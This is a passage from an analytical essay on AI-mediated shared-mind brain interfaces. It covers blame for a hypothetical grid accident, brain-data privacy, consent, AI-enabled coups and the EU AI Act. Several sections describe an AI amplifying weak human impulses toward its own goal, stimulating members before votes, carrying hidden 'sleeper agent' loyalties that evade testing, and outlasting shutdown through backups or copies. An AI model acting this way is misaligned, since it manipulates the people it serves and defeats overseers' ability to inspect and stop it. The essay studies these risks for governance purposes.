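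Lyreskog and colleagues sort such cases by how directly a technology acts on people's brains and how freely information flows among the participants. A group chat is indirect, while most present brain-to-brain interfaces are direct but send signals mainly one way. Software that pools the judgements of a large crowd is indirect but carries information in many directions. The hardest cases are direct and carry signals in every direction, as the engineers' two-way link does. Lyreskog and colleagues call these MacroMinds, and distinguish weak ones, in which people collaborate, from strong ones, which create a new entity. They don't give a test for when a new entity has appeared, which is what the investigators would most need.

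They also define a collective mind partly as a network that challenges existing models of collective action. Oddly, a good enough theory of responsibility would then stop such networks from being collective minds, even though nothing about them had changed. Their more useful advice is to look at how the technology works, where people use it and whether they can undo its effects, instead of asking whether responsibility is individual or collective.

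Lyreskog and colleagues call the computer that combines everyone's contributions the Organizer. The better it works and the more people take part, the harder it is to work out why the network made a particular decision. They also suggest that the people connected to an Organizer might accidentally "support" it into becoming an agent, much as doctors and relatives can help a patient make a competent decision about complex surgery. The comparison is strained, because the patient already has a life that the decision affects, and the helpers mainly add information and advice. Adding some human judgement to an AI wouldn't obviously give it anything of its own to answer for.

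### The case for becoming one

Danaher and Petersen argue that merging into one mind could be good. They first note that moral views change. Many Europeans in the late 1700s accepted slavery, and the present attachment to the individual may also be a mistake. They recognise that openness to new values requires some standard for judging them, so they describe four benefits of merging.

Merging minds could make people more intimate by removing the mental barriers between them, and could help them solve problems too large for anyone alone. It could make them less selfish, because people who no longer saw themselves as separate would have less reason to favour themselves. It could also give their lives meaning by making them part of something larger, which might outlive their bodies.

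The claim about selfishness matters most for the injured technician, and it is doubtful. Lyreskog and colleagues find it unclear how a collective mind would make people more impartial. Matthews notes that people tend to adopt the feelings and habits of groups they already identify with, and worries that this could be a problem for closely connected brains. Five engineers could care about each other as much as about themselves and still care no more than before about a technician outside the link.

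Korsgaard and another philosopher, Tim Christie, object that individuality isn't easy to give up, because each person has to act through one body. Christie adds that human beings are biologically separate, unlike the members of a beehive. Danaher and Petersen reply that both critics accept technology could change this. They also cite the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he experiences himself as a series of short-lived selves. But his selves all share one body, so other people know whom to hold to a promise. Five linked people would have five bodies, and others would have to decide which of them a promise bound.

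Danaher and Petersen also answer the objection that communist regimes tried something similar, with terrible results. They say these regimes didn't aim to create a group mind, and that much of the suffering came from forcing an ideal on people who didn't want it. Their proposal would therefore require consent.

They add that a merged group could count as one large individual, which would keep much of what people value about individuality. That individual could presumably be blamed too, but any penalty would still fall on the five people in it, including Eva, even though she was on a break.

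### Who is to blame for the accident

People are usually responsible for a harm only if they knew, or were in a position to know, what was likely to happen and had enough control to prevent it. If nobody meets both conditions, there is a responsibility gap. Here, finding the causes of the accident doesn't settle who deserves the blame, because every part of the sequence was necessary. Without Ben's impulse, the AI would have had nothing to raise. Without the AI's change, his signal would have been too weak to count, and an objection from any of the other three would have stopped the step.

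Ben lacked control, because people can't choose every thought that crosses their mind, and he hadn't tried to propose anything. He also lacked knowledge unless someone had told him that the AI raised weak signals. Trimper, Wolpe and Rommelfanger (2014), in *When “I” becomes “We”*, cite an argument by Tamburrini that people who use a BCI accept some responsibility for what the machine does. For instance, the user of a brain-controlled wheelchair may be at fault if it damages someone's property. But a wheelchair user decides to move. Ben made no such decision and, at most, accepted a general risk when he joined the group.

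Ana, Carla and Dan had more control, since any of them could have stopped the step. Whether they had the knowledge depends on what reached them. At 300 words a minute, someone can read 25 words in five seconds, which is enough for a clear warning that a technician is on the line. If they only perceived a flicker at one spot on an imagined map, they may not have known there was anything to object to. If the AI had made them calmer beforehand, they had less control than a veto normally gives. One of them may also have tried to object, and the decoder missed it.

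If they did see a clear warning, Carla couldn't excuse herself by saying that Ana and Dan had also kept quiet. Blomberg and Hindriks, whom Lyreskog and colleagues quote, argue that sharing a bad act with others doesn't reduce anyone's blame for it. If robots replaced the others and made the same contribution, the remaining person would be just as much at fault. Their example involves deliberate harm, but the reasoning seems to apply to carelessness too.

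Eva neither knew what was happening at the time nor controlled it. Lyreskog and colleagues compare someone in her position to tissue transplanted into a brain after its owner has done something wrong. The owner is still responsible, but the new tissue had no part in the wrongdoing. Eva would share the blame only for something she had done earlier, such as voting for the five-second rule.

The group as a whole had control, because its members could have stopped the step. But its knowledge may have been divided among them. Suppose Dan knew that the technician was out repairing a line and Ana knew which line was next in the plan, but neither knew both facts. That might excuse an ordinary team, but it is a weaker excuse for a linked group, whose purpose is to bring such facts together.

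The AI company controlled how the system treated weak signals, although it had no say in this step. It may not have foreseen this accident, but it should have known that amplifying weak signals would sometimes make the system treat a passing thought as an order. The company was careless if it never tested for that.

Whoever chose the combination rule, perhaps a manager at the power company, decided that silence would count as approval even for a step that could kill someone. That person controlled the rule and could easily have foreseen the danger, but they might not have known that the AI could create a proposal nobody had made. If the AI company had disclosed this, they would probably be the clearest person to blame.

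The AI had the crew rosters and the final say over Ben's signal, so in practice it had more information and control than anyone. But it seems to lack the standing to be held responsible. It can't make amends to the technician, and it isn't clear that it could understand why it should. Blaming it would also be convenient for the people who built it and chose its settings.

In this case, the gap may be smaller than it first looks, since two people or organisations made careless choices before the accident. The gap would be real if both had tested the system thoroughly and the AI had started raising weak signals only after months of learning on the job. Even then, it would be hard to claim such a gap after a second accident, because anyone who left the setting on after the first would know what it could do. The technician could also be compensated before anyone settles who was responsible, because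 a contract or a law can require someone to pay regardless of fault.

### Holding the group responsible

The same problem would arise in the armed forces. Trimper and colleagues imagine a soldier with a helmet camera. A second soldier elsewhere watches the video and sends warnings straight to the first soldier's brain. This could save time, but if the first soldier kills a civilian, it may be unclear who is responsible. The second soldier might have sent a false warning on purpose, the software might have altered a true one, or the first soldier might have misunderstood it.

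For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) asked 33 participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, to identify problems that AI and human enhancement could create for national security. Brain-to-brain interfaces were among the final 12 issues, in the group expected to matter most in ten years or more. Hereth and colleagues ask whether collective responsibility would suit these interfaces better than individual responsibility, but don't answer the question.

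Collective responsibility has some merit. If several soldiers' brains produced a decision together, singling out the one who pulled the trigger could be arbitrary. Members of a unit that answered as a whole would also have a reason to check their equipment and report mistakes. But a commenter on Lyreskog's summary points out that companies already use collective responsibility to protect individuals. The company pays a fine, which may be tax-deductible, and nobody goes to prison. A military unit could use a brain link to protect its members in the same way.

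Lyreskog and colleagues report that the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Neil Levy set a strict standard for genuinely collective responsibility. The group must have its own identity and intention, it must perform the action itself, and its responsibility must be more than the sum of its members'. The engineers would fail this standard because they never formed an intention about the line. It makes more sense to hold the group responsible for what it decided together, such as accepting the rule about silence, and to judge the members separately for the rest.

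Lyreskog and colleagues tentatively suggest that the answer depends on whether the merger can be reversed. If nobody could separate the people in a merged mind, they would have to be treated as one individual, but if they could be separated, each could answer as a member of the group. However, the people in an inseparable group might have played very different parts, and punishing the group would punish all of them. A company could also make it harder to hold its customers individually accountable by making its implants harder to disconnect.

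Suppose two people merge their minds completely, commit a crime and then disconnect. Lyreskog and colleagues consider whether the two are responsible together, whether each is responsible alone, and whether nobody is responsible any more because the agent that committed the crime no longer exists. The last answer is hard to accept, because people who merged could then escape blame by disconnecting.

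They also suggest holding members responsible only for harms that they meant the merged mind to cause or could foresee. Members would not be responsible if they couldn't have known that they would become part of that mind. For the engineers, this works better than reversibility because responsibility would depend on what each person knew before the accident, though somebody has to collect evidence of that.

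### What a record would need to contain

A log of "one proposal, no objections" would be misleading here. The investigators would also need to know:

- the strength of each member's signal, and how sure the decoder was of its meaning
- what the AI did to the signal, including how much it raised it and on what grounds
- what the AI showed or sent to each member, when, and in what form
- any stimulation in the hours before the decision that might have affected a member's mood
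- faint or unclear signals that could have been objections
- the combination rule and weights in use, the version of the AI, and who had approved each of them

The members' own accounts couldn't replace this record. Split-brain patients sincerely give false explanations for their choices, and people in other experiments misjudged what they had caused when they received wrong feedback. If an investigator asked Carla why she hadn't objected, she might give an answer that she believed but that had little to do with what had happened.

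The record would also have to include the weak impulses that the AI ignored. Suppose each of the four connected engineers has a passing impulse in favour of any given step 10% of the time, independently of the others. At any one moment, the chance that at least one of them has it is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). If the AI could choose among ten separate moments, the chance would rise to more than 98%. An AI with the goal of switching on the line could therefore nearly always find a human impulse in favour of doing so. To tell whether Ben's impulse had started the process or only served as a pretext, the investigators would need to know how often the AI had ignored similar impulses, including impulses to wait.

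That means storing thoughts that people never chose to express. The same recordings might show that Dan wanted to go home, or that Carla found Ben irritating. Hildt reports a proposal by Ienca and Andorno for a "right to brain privacy", which would protect information from people's brains against illegitimate access and leaks. They argue that brain data can identify a person and so deserves protection as personal information. Raw recordings also become more revealing as decoders improve, so an employer who kept them for ten years might learn things that nobody could have read when the engineer agreed to the recording.

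Members who know about the record might try to avoid certain thoughts at work, because a stray impulse could end up as evidence. A link meant to bring half-formed doubts into the open would then give members a reason to suppress those doubts.

One compromise would be to keep a full record of what the AI received from the decoder, what it changed and what it sent, but to seal the members' brain recordings. An independent body could hold the recordings, open them only after a serious accident, and otherwise delete them after a month. This would work reasonably well for an electrocution, but less well for a harm that took a year to appear, such as a gradual bias against one district. Even the AI's record would reveal a good deal about the members, since it would include the decoder's guesses about their thoughts.

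It would be better for the system not to act on weak signals. If it responded only to messages that members had deliberately sent, the record would need little more than those messages and what members had received. But the group would lose information people hadn't expressed, which helped in the drone experiments when the AI's advice was wrong. Weak signals could still prompt a question, such as whether Ben wants to propose switching on the line. He would then have to say yes, and everyone would know who had made the proposal.

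The same records would help people decide who deserves credit. Trimper and colleagues ask who owns an idea that comes from a brain-to-brain link. If the engineers' next plan were worth patenting, Ben's weak impulse and the AI's changes to it would become valuable, and all five engineers, the power company and the AI company might claim a share.

### Consent

Hildt argues that everyone in a network of linked brains must give free and informed consent, both as a sender and as a receiver. They need to know what the system will record and pass on, and how it could affect their privacy, agency and identity. She accepts that this may be difficult. Nobody could tell Ana how five years on the link would affect her, because no one has been linked for that long.

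The more basic difficulty is that the link might change the person who consented. Danaher and Petersen discuss the objection that joining a hivemind would be like agreeing to slavery. They reply that slavery is terrible partly because slaves keep their sense of individuality but lose their freedom. If members of a hivemind remain individual enough, they should be free to leave. If their individuality dissolves, joining is more like euthanasia or suicide, which some people think a person can rationally consent to.

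This leaves out what seems the most worrying case. A member could remain an individual with every right to leave, but the link could remove their wish to leave. Outsiders would see someone who seemed happy to stay. Danaher and Petersen recommend trying moderate forms of merging before doing anything irreversible. That is sensible, but the trial would have to include long periods off the link, so that members could judge the link without being influenced by it.

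The speed of a merger also matters. Zohny and Savulescu distinguish the direct links between a person's memories, intentions and character at different times from the chain those links form. An 80-year-old may remember almost nothing from age eight, but an unbroken chain of overlapping memories and plans connects the two. A sudden merger could break so many direct links at once that it would be a kind of death for the earlier person, with a new merged identity in their place. A gradual merger could preserve those links.

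Gradual merging therefore seems safer, but it makes consent harder to interpret. Suppose Ana agrees to a slightly deeper link every month. By December, the link has been influencing her for eleven months, and each step may have made the next seem more natural. Before starting, she could instruct her doctors in writing to disconnect her for a month each year, whatever she says at the time. But if she refuses in the second year, the doctors must decide whether to follow her signed instruction or her current refusal. Zohny and Savulescu think advance directives may be of limited help in such cases. An instruction to disconnect her temporarily seems easier to defend than one to disconnect her for good, because she could still decide to go back.

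People may also join because others expect them to. Hereth and colleagues point out that soldiers could feel intense pressure to accept an enhancement even without a direct order. If they refused, their comrades might think them disloyal, and they could lose promotions or good assignments. The engineers would face milder pressure. If four of them had already had the surgery and the link worked best with five, Eva would find it hard to be the only one to refuse.

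### Leaving, and what stays behind

A right to leave isn't worth much to someone who can no longer manage without the link. Hereth and colleagues describe a soldier whose implant provides an extra sense, such as the ability to detect electric fields. The sense could become part of how the soldier experiences the world. If the army removed or switched off the implant when the soldier's service ended, the loss could feel like a disability that the army had imposed. An engineer who had kept ten years of working knowledge in an exocortex might feel much the same if she lost access to it when she resigned.

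Disconnecting from a shared mind could be hard, judging by what happens to people who lack the main connection between the two halves of the brain. People born without it have relatively few problems, according to Zohny and Savulescu, because their brains learn to use other pathways. Patients who lose it through surgery show the strange divisions described above. If adults' brains came to rely on a link to the same extent, disconnecting might be more like the surgery than like switching off a phone. Nobody knows whether their brains would come to rely on it that much, and a link carrying a few bits per second surely wouldn't have this effect.

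Members would therefore need to practise leaving while it was still easy. A group could require everyone to do their job without the link for a few days every month, and treat any decline in their work as a warning. The company could also promise to support an implant for as long as its owner needed it, and set aside money for this in case the company failed. Neither measure would protect the people who stayed. If the group depended on Ana's knowledge of old substations, her leaving would harm their work, and they might press her to stay.

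Shared memories are harder to deal with than shared equipment. If Ana leaves, the company could delete her files from the exocortex, but it couldn't delete what Ben had learned from them. Ordinarily, colleagues who part keep what they remember and leave the documents behind. That rule would work for facts about substations, but it seems inadequate if Ben also remembers Ana's fear during the flood as if it were his own, since she may never have meant to tell him about it.

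If memories passed between members without any sign of their origin, they could also mislead later investigations. Ana might sincerely remember wanting to switch on the line when the impulse had been Ben's. Labelling every transferred memory with its source would help, provided that members could perceive the label at the time and outsiders could check it afterwards. But memories that had already blended with a member's own might no longer be separate enough to label.

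## What people outside the link can see and stop

Even if the five engineers controlled their AI perfectly, someone would still have to control the engineers. They answer to a power company, regulators and courts. A cabinet or the leadership of an AI company could use the same equipment and answer to far fewer people.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could weaken this check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. They could build secret loyalties into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. Or they could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking. The report describes a future danger, since it is about AI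 that surpasses the best human experts in these fields. Solving the alignment problem wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI that faithfully obeyed a small group would be very useful in a coup.

The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse or tell someone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and an AI workforce could do large projects without anyone having to persuade so many people. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or telling someone. The chance that nobody does is about 0.6%, compared with about 77% if the plot needs only five people.

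A two-way link could make the remaining five calmer or more loyal. If that cut each person's chance of refusing from 5% to 1%, the plot would go ahead 95% of the time. The link could also expose a dissenter early, because an exocortex that recorded continuously might detect an engineer's intention to report her colleagues before she told anyone. Today's implants couldn't do this, because they mostly detect attempts to move or speak. Giving each member a veto wouldn't help outsiders if all five liked the plan.

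The plotters might not keep the power they had seized. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who take power this way have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have removed the main obstacle to its achieving them.

Jack Rafferty applied a similar worry to whole countries. *A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020) rated the danger from BCIs as high as that from nuclear war. The journal version (Rafferty, 2021) starts from the fact that totalitarian governments fall to invasion or dissent. Nuclear weapons already deter invasion. Read access would let a government find people who hide their doubts, including its own officials, and write access would let it punish those doubts or prevent them from forming. Rafferty concludes that dictatorships with this technology would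 never fall. Democracies would still sometimes collapse, so over the centuries every country would become a permanent dictatorship.

It matters a lot whether dictatorships never fall or only rarely fall. As an illustration, if 0.5% of democracies collapse each year and 1.5% of dictatorships become democracies, three quarters of countries will be democracies in the long run. If no dictatorship ever falls, half of the democracies will be gone after about 140 years, and eventually all of them. But if 0.1% of dictatorships still fell each year, about 17% of countries would be democracies in the long run. That would be terrible, but countries could still escape dictatorship.

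A rate of exactly zero is hard to believe. A government would have to perform surgery on nearly everyone, and somebody would have to maintain the implants. Rulers also die, and their successors might fight over the controls. Rafferty assumes that stimulation could attach loyalty or hatred to particular people and ideas, but the clinical evidence so far shows only broad changes in mood.

AI could make those operations unnecessary. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a regime would need the loyalty of only the few people who controlled the machines, and a shared-mind interface would connect those people. This scenario, which combines Forethought's argument with Rafferty's, seems more plausible than implanting a whole nation, because it needs a handful of operations instead of millions.

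### Whether everyone could have one

Musk's answer to monopoly is that anyone who wants an AI extension should be able to have one. When he explained this to Wait But Why in 2017, the plan also relied on OpenAI, which he and Altman had founded as a non-profit laboratory that would publish its discoveries so that no single inventor got far ahead. Urban admitted that publishing would help bad actors too, but he thought thousands of competing systems would be safer than one. OpenAI has since stopped publishing its best models and sells access to them, so wide access to the AI already depends on a company's terms.

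Wide access to the implants looks even harder, since barely a hundred people have received one. If each surgical robot could operate on ten people a day, 300 days a year, reaching a billion people within ten years would take about 33,000 robots. The first users would have those ten years to build on their lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on a huge scale or shaping regulation in its favour. The forum post *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* adds that anyone able to develop such technology probably already has far more power than most people, and could move faster and more cheaply by skipping safeguards.

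The first users probably wouldn't spread the technology out of goodwill. Governments could pay for the surgery or force the first users to license the technology, but they would have to act before those users had much influence over them. A headset that needed no surgery would spread far more easily.

The first users' lead might come mostly from the AI, which others can use without an operation. At 2026 data rates, a healthy person with an implant can tell an AI little more than a person with a keyboard can. Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Both measures address monopoly more directly than selling implants would.

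Wide access to implants could make matters worse. If a billion people chose implants that could write to the brain and took updates from one company, they would be in the situation Rafferty fears. In 2017, the Kurzweil Library asked how users could be sure that a repressive government, or people with newer software, wouldn't control them. Musk's argument needs implants that nobody can control from outside, a much stronger requirement than wide access.

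Powerful AI is harder to regulate when more developers can build it, because regulators have more of them to watch. McCay and two colleagues (2026) suggest that brain data from neurotechnology could help researchers build frontier models with less data and energy, which could let more companies and countries build them. They present this as a hypothesis, and leave open whether AI modelled on the brain might also be safer.

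### Links between rivals

On the other hand, neural links could make powerful people easier to trust. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, suggests that American and Chinese leaders might use them to verify that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation, argues more generally that nuclear agreements became possible only once rivals had the technology to check each other's warheads and uranium. AI agreements would need similar technology.

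Nobody has a brain-based lie detector that would work on a head of state. Suppose one existed that was right 95% of the time, and that one leader in ten would lie about complying. Only 0.6% of the leaders it cleared would be lying, well below the original 10%, but about a third of those it flagged would be telling the truth. If leaders could train themselves to pass half the time when lying, the test would hardly be worth using, because 5.5% of those it cleared would be liars.

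The leader would also have to know the facts, since a president whose generals had hidden a data centre from them could pass without lying. Both sides would have to trust the device, although each would suspect the other of tampering with it or using it to collect state secrets. And the answer would have to stay true afterwards, even though the leader could change their mind. It might be better to question dozens of engineers at the data centres, because they know what the machines are doing and it's harder to keep all of them ignorant.

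This use requires only read access and a few hours in a room. The two leaders don't need to share an AI or think together, so the argument supports research into lie detection much more than it supports shared-mind interfaces. The detector would also help a dictator find disloyal officials. Whether it did more good than harm would depend on whether powerful people had to take the test themselves or only gave it to others.

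A linked group of trusted people would be safer than an AI acting alone only if the group prevented more harm than it caused. If an AI acting alone had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the group would prevent half of those disasters, the group would reduce the total risk only if its own chance of abusing the AI was below about 5%. Its members would also have to remain trustworthy once connected, which nobody can promise in advance. And this comparison is relevant only if the real alternative is an AI acting alone. A team using keyboards could provide much of the same supervision, and outsiders could read what its members typed.

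### What outsiders could inspect

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe. It also argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. For a linked group, the first of those means is inspection.

The combination rule is the easiest part to check. An inspector could read the code, run last month's recorded signals through it and see whether it produced the same decisions as last month. The inspector could also check whether a member had any influence by turning her approvals into objections and counting how many decisions changed. This test wouldn't detect a decoder that had turned her objections into approvals before they reached the rule, because the rule would be working correctly on false inputs.

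Inspectors could catch an unapproved update by computing a hash of the running model's file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But a model that kept learning while in use would have a new fingerprint every day, and a matching fingerprint only proves that the model is the approved one, not that it is safe. Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. If a secret loyalty appeared in response to one input in a million, 10,000 random tests would have a 1% chance of finding it.

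Stimulation logs would list when each member received a pulse and how strong it was. A separate meter inside the implant should keep these logs, since an AI that controlled them could leave pulses out. Nobody outside the link could tell what the pulses meant, because that depends on how each member's brain responds, and the best guide to those responses is the translator model that inspectors are trying to check. Inspectors could still look for suspicious timing. If Ana received more stimulation in the minutes before votes on which she had doubts, someone should find out why, even without knowing what the pulses did.

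Outsiders could also interview members separately while they are disconnected. Members might mention pressure from colleagues or say they no longer agree with last week's plan. Their testimony is least reliable on the most important point, whether the link changed their minds, because people often can't tell where their own decisions came from, and the link's effects might outlast the interview. Outsiders therefore learn little if all five members sincerely say that everything is fine, and interviews are most useful when they contradict the logs.

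All of these checks work only if the group lets inspectors in. The power company could make access a condition of the engineers' jobs. A group that had replaced most of its staff with AI could refuse, and it might have few employees left to leak the records.

### What outsiders could stop

Cutting the electricity is the most obvious way to stop the system. It works if the AI runs in one known data centre and nobody has copied it elsewhere. But data centres have backup generators and implants have batteries, so the link might keep running after the power is cut. Switching off the members' implants could also hurt someone who had come to depend on one.

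Outsiders could instead disconnect the AI from the members or from the grid's controls. The implants could stay on, and the AI's records would survive for investigators. But engineers can be wrong about which connections exist, as OpenAI's engineers were about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Taking away the group's authority to act looks more promising, because outsiders wouldn't need to understand anything that happened inside the link. The grid's switches could reject the group's commands unless the group had a current permit, which someone who had never joined the link would have to renew every few hours. If nobody renewed it, the switches would stay as they were. But the person renewing the permit could become careless and approve it every time without looking.

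The system's speed also affects how much people outside the link can stop. A system that takes one step a second completes 900 steps in the 15 minutes that supervisors might need to notice a problem and agree to stop it. If the switches allowed only 20 hard-to-reverse steps an hour, the system would complete five of those in the same time. The limit would sometimes delay repairs, which is a serious drawback during a blackout.

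Outsiders can't stop a linked group by withdrawing its authority if the group is itself the highest authority. A supervisor can stop five engineers because the police, the courts and the switches' manufacturer would back the supervisor. If the linked group were a government whose army consisted of machines, there might be nobody left to enforce a withdrawn permit. To prevent this, Forethought advises that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, a limit that has to take effect before the machines arrive. The AI might also refuse to help. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* reports that Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models forbid helping any group to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate" degrees of control. This rule is worth having, but an insider with access to a version trained without it could use that version instead.

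Rafferty considers more drastic remedies for a country already under such a regime. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy all implants in an area, since people can't move around inside a shielding cage. It would also damage hospitals and power grids. Rafferty expects freed users to return to their uninfluenced state, but what their brains had learned over years of stimulation might remain. Cyberattacks could switch implants off more selectively, but enemies could exploit the same weaknesses. Hereth and colleagues list the hacking of BCIs among the main security problems of the coming decades.

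### The EU's rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal test for the engineers' arrangement. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so it would probably apply if the engineers' AI had that role. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

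The article doesn't require an overseer to be outside the system, so a linked member could probably hold the position formally. She might also do the job properly with a read-only implant, but with a two-way link she would have trouble staying aware of her reliance on the AI, because the AI could increase it without her noticing. A court could decide that a system able to alter its overseers isn't open to effective oversight. That seems the better reading, but no court has considered the question.

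The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Two linked people would meet the required number, but their verifications might not be separate. The Act's preamble suggests that automatically logging each person's verification can be enough, and a linked pair could easily produce two log entries.

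The rule's purpose supports the opposite conclusion. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both confirm 5.5%. If the link makes them always agree, both confirm 10%, the same as one person working alone. Two linked people could satisfy the rule's purpose if each recorded a verdict before the link opened. The rule also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

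None of this binds anyone yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make this easier. An AI that calmed a group of linked engineers before a dangerous vote might well break this rule, though a regulator would need the stimulation logs to prove it. But the Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively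 for military, defence or national security purposes, where a linked group could do the most to concentrate power.

### Devices, brain data and neurorights

Medical device regulators control whether anyone can get an implant. Neuralink's implant is still in trials. An implant for healthy engineers would need the FDA's permission too, because American law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. But the FDA weighs benefits and risks for the person who has the implant. It would want to know whether the electrodes could injure Ana, but it has no obvious reason to ask what five people with implants could do to everyone else.

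European medical device law also covers some equipment with no medical purpose, such as devices that stimulate the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields. The entry on brain stimulation doesn't mention ultrasound, which Merge Labs hopes to use, or devices that only record brain activity.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It is in effect but not binding, and a treaty doesn't seem close. GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* describes international discussions as exploratory and predicts that coordination will come from dialogue and standards instead of one comprehensive agreement.

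Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data, so the protection has some force. But a bill to set detailed rules, which senators introduced in 2020, had not become law by the end of 2025.

At least four American states protect neural data by statute. Colorado's law has applied since August 2024, California's since January 2025, Montana's since October 2025 and Connecticut's since July 2026. Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses it, or means to use it, to identify a person, and a decoder that works out what Ana wants may not be doing that. The privacy laws that Colorado and Connecticut extended don't cover people acting as employees, but California's does, so the engineers would have more rights over their recordings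 in California than in Colorado.

All of these laws deal with one person's brain, one device or one AI system. They don't limit how many people may connect to the same AI, or give outsiders a right to inspect the link. They also don't require anyone to publish the combination rule, appoint an overseer who isn't on the link, or disclose that they are linked. If five directors of a company joined a shared-mind interface, these laws would let them cast five separate votes without telling the shareholders about the link.
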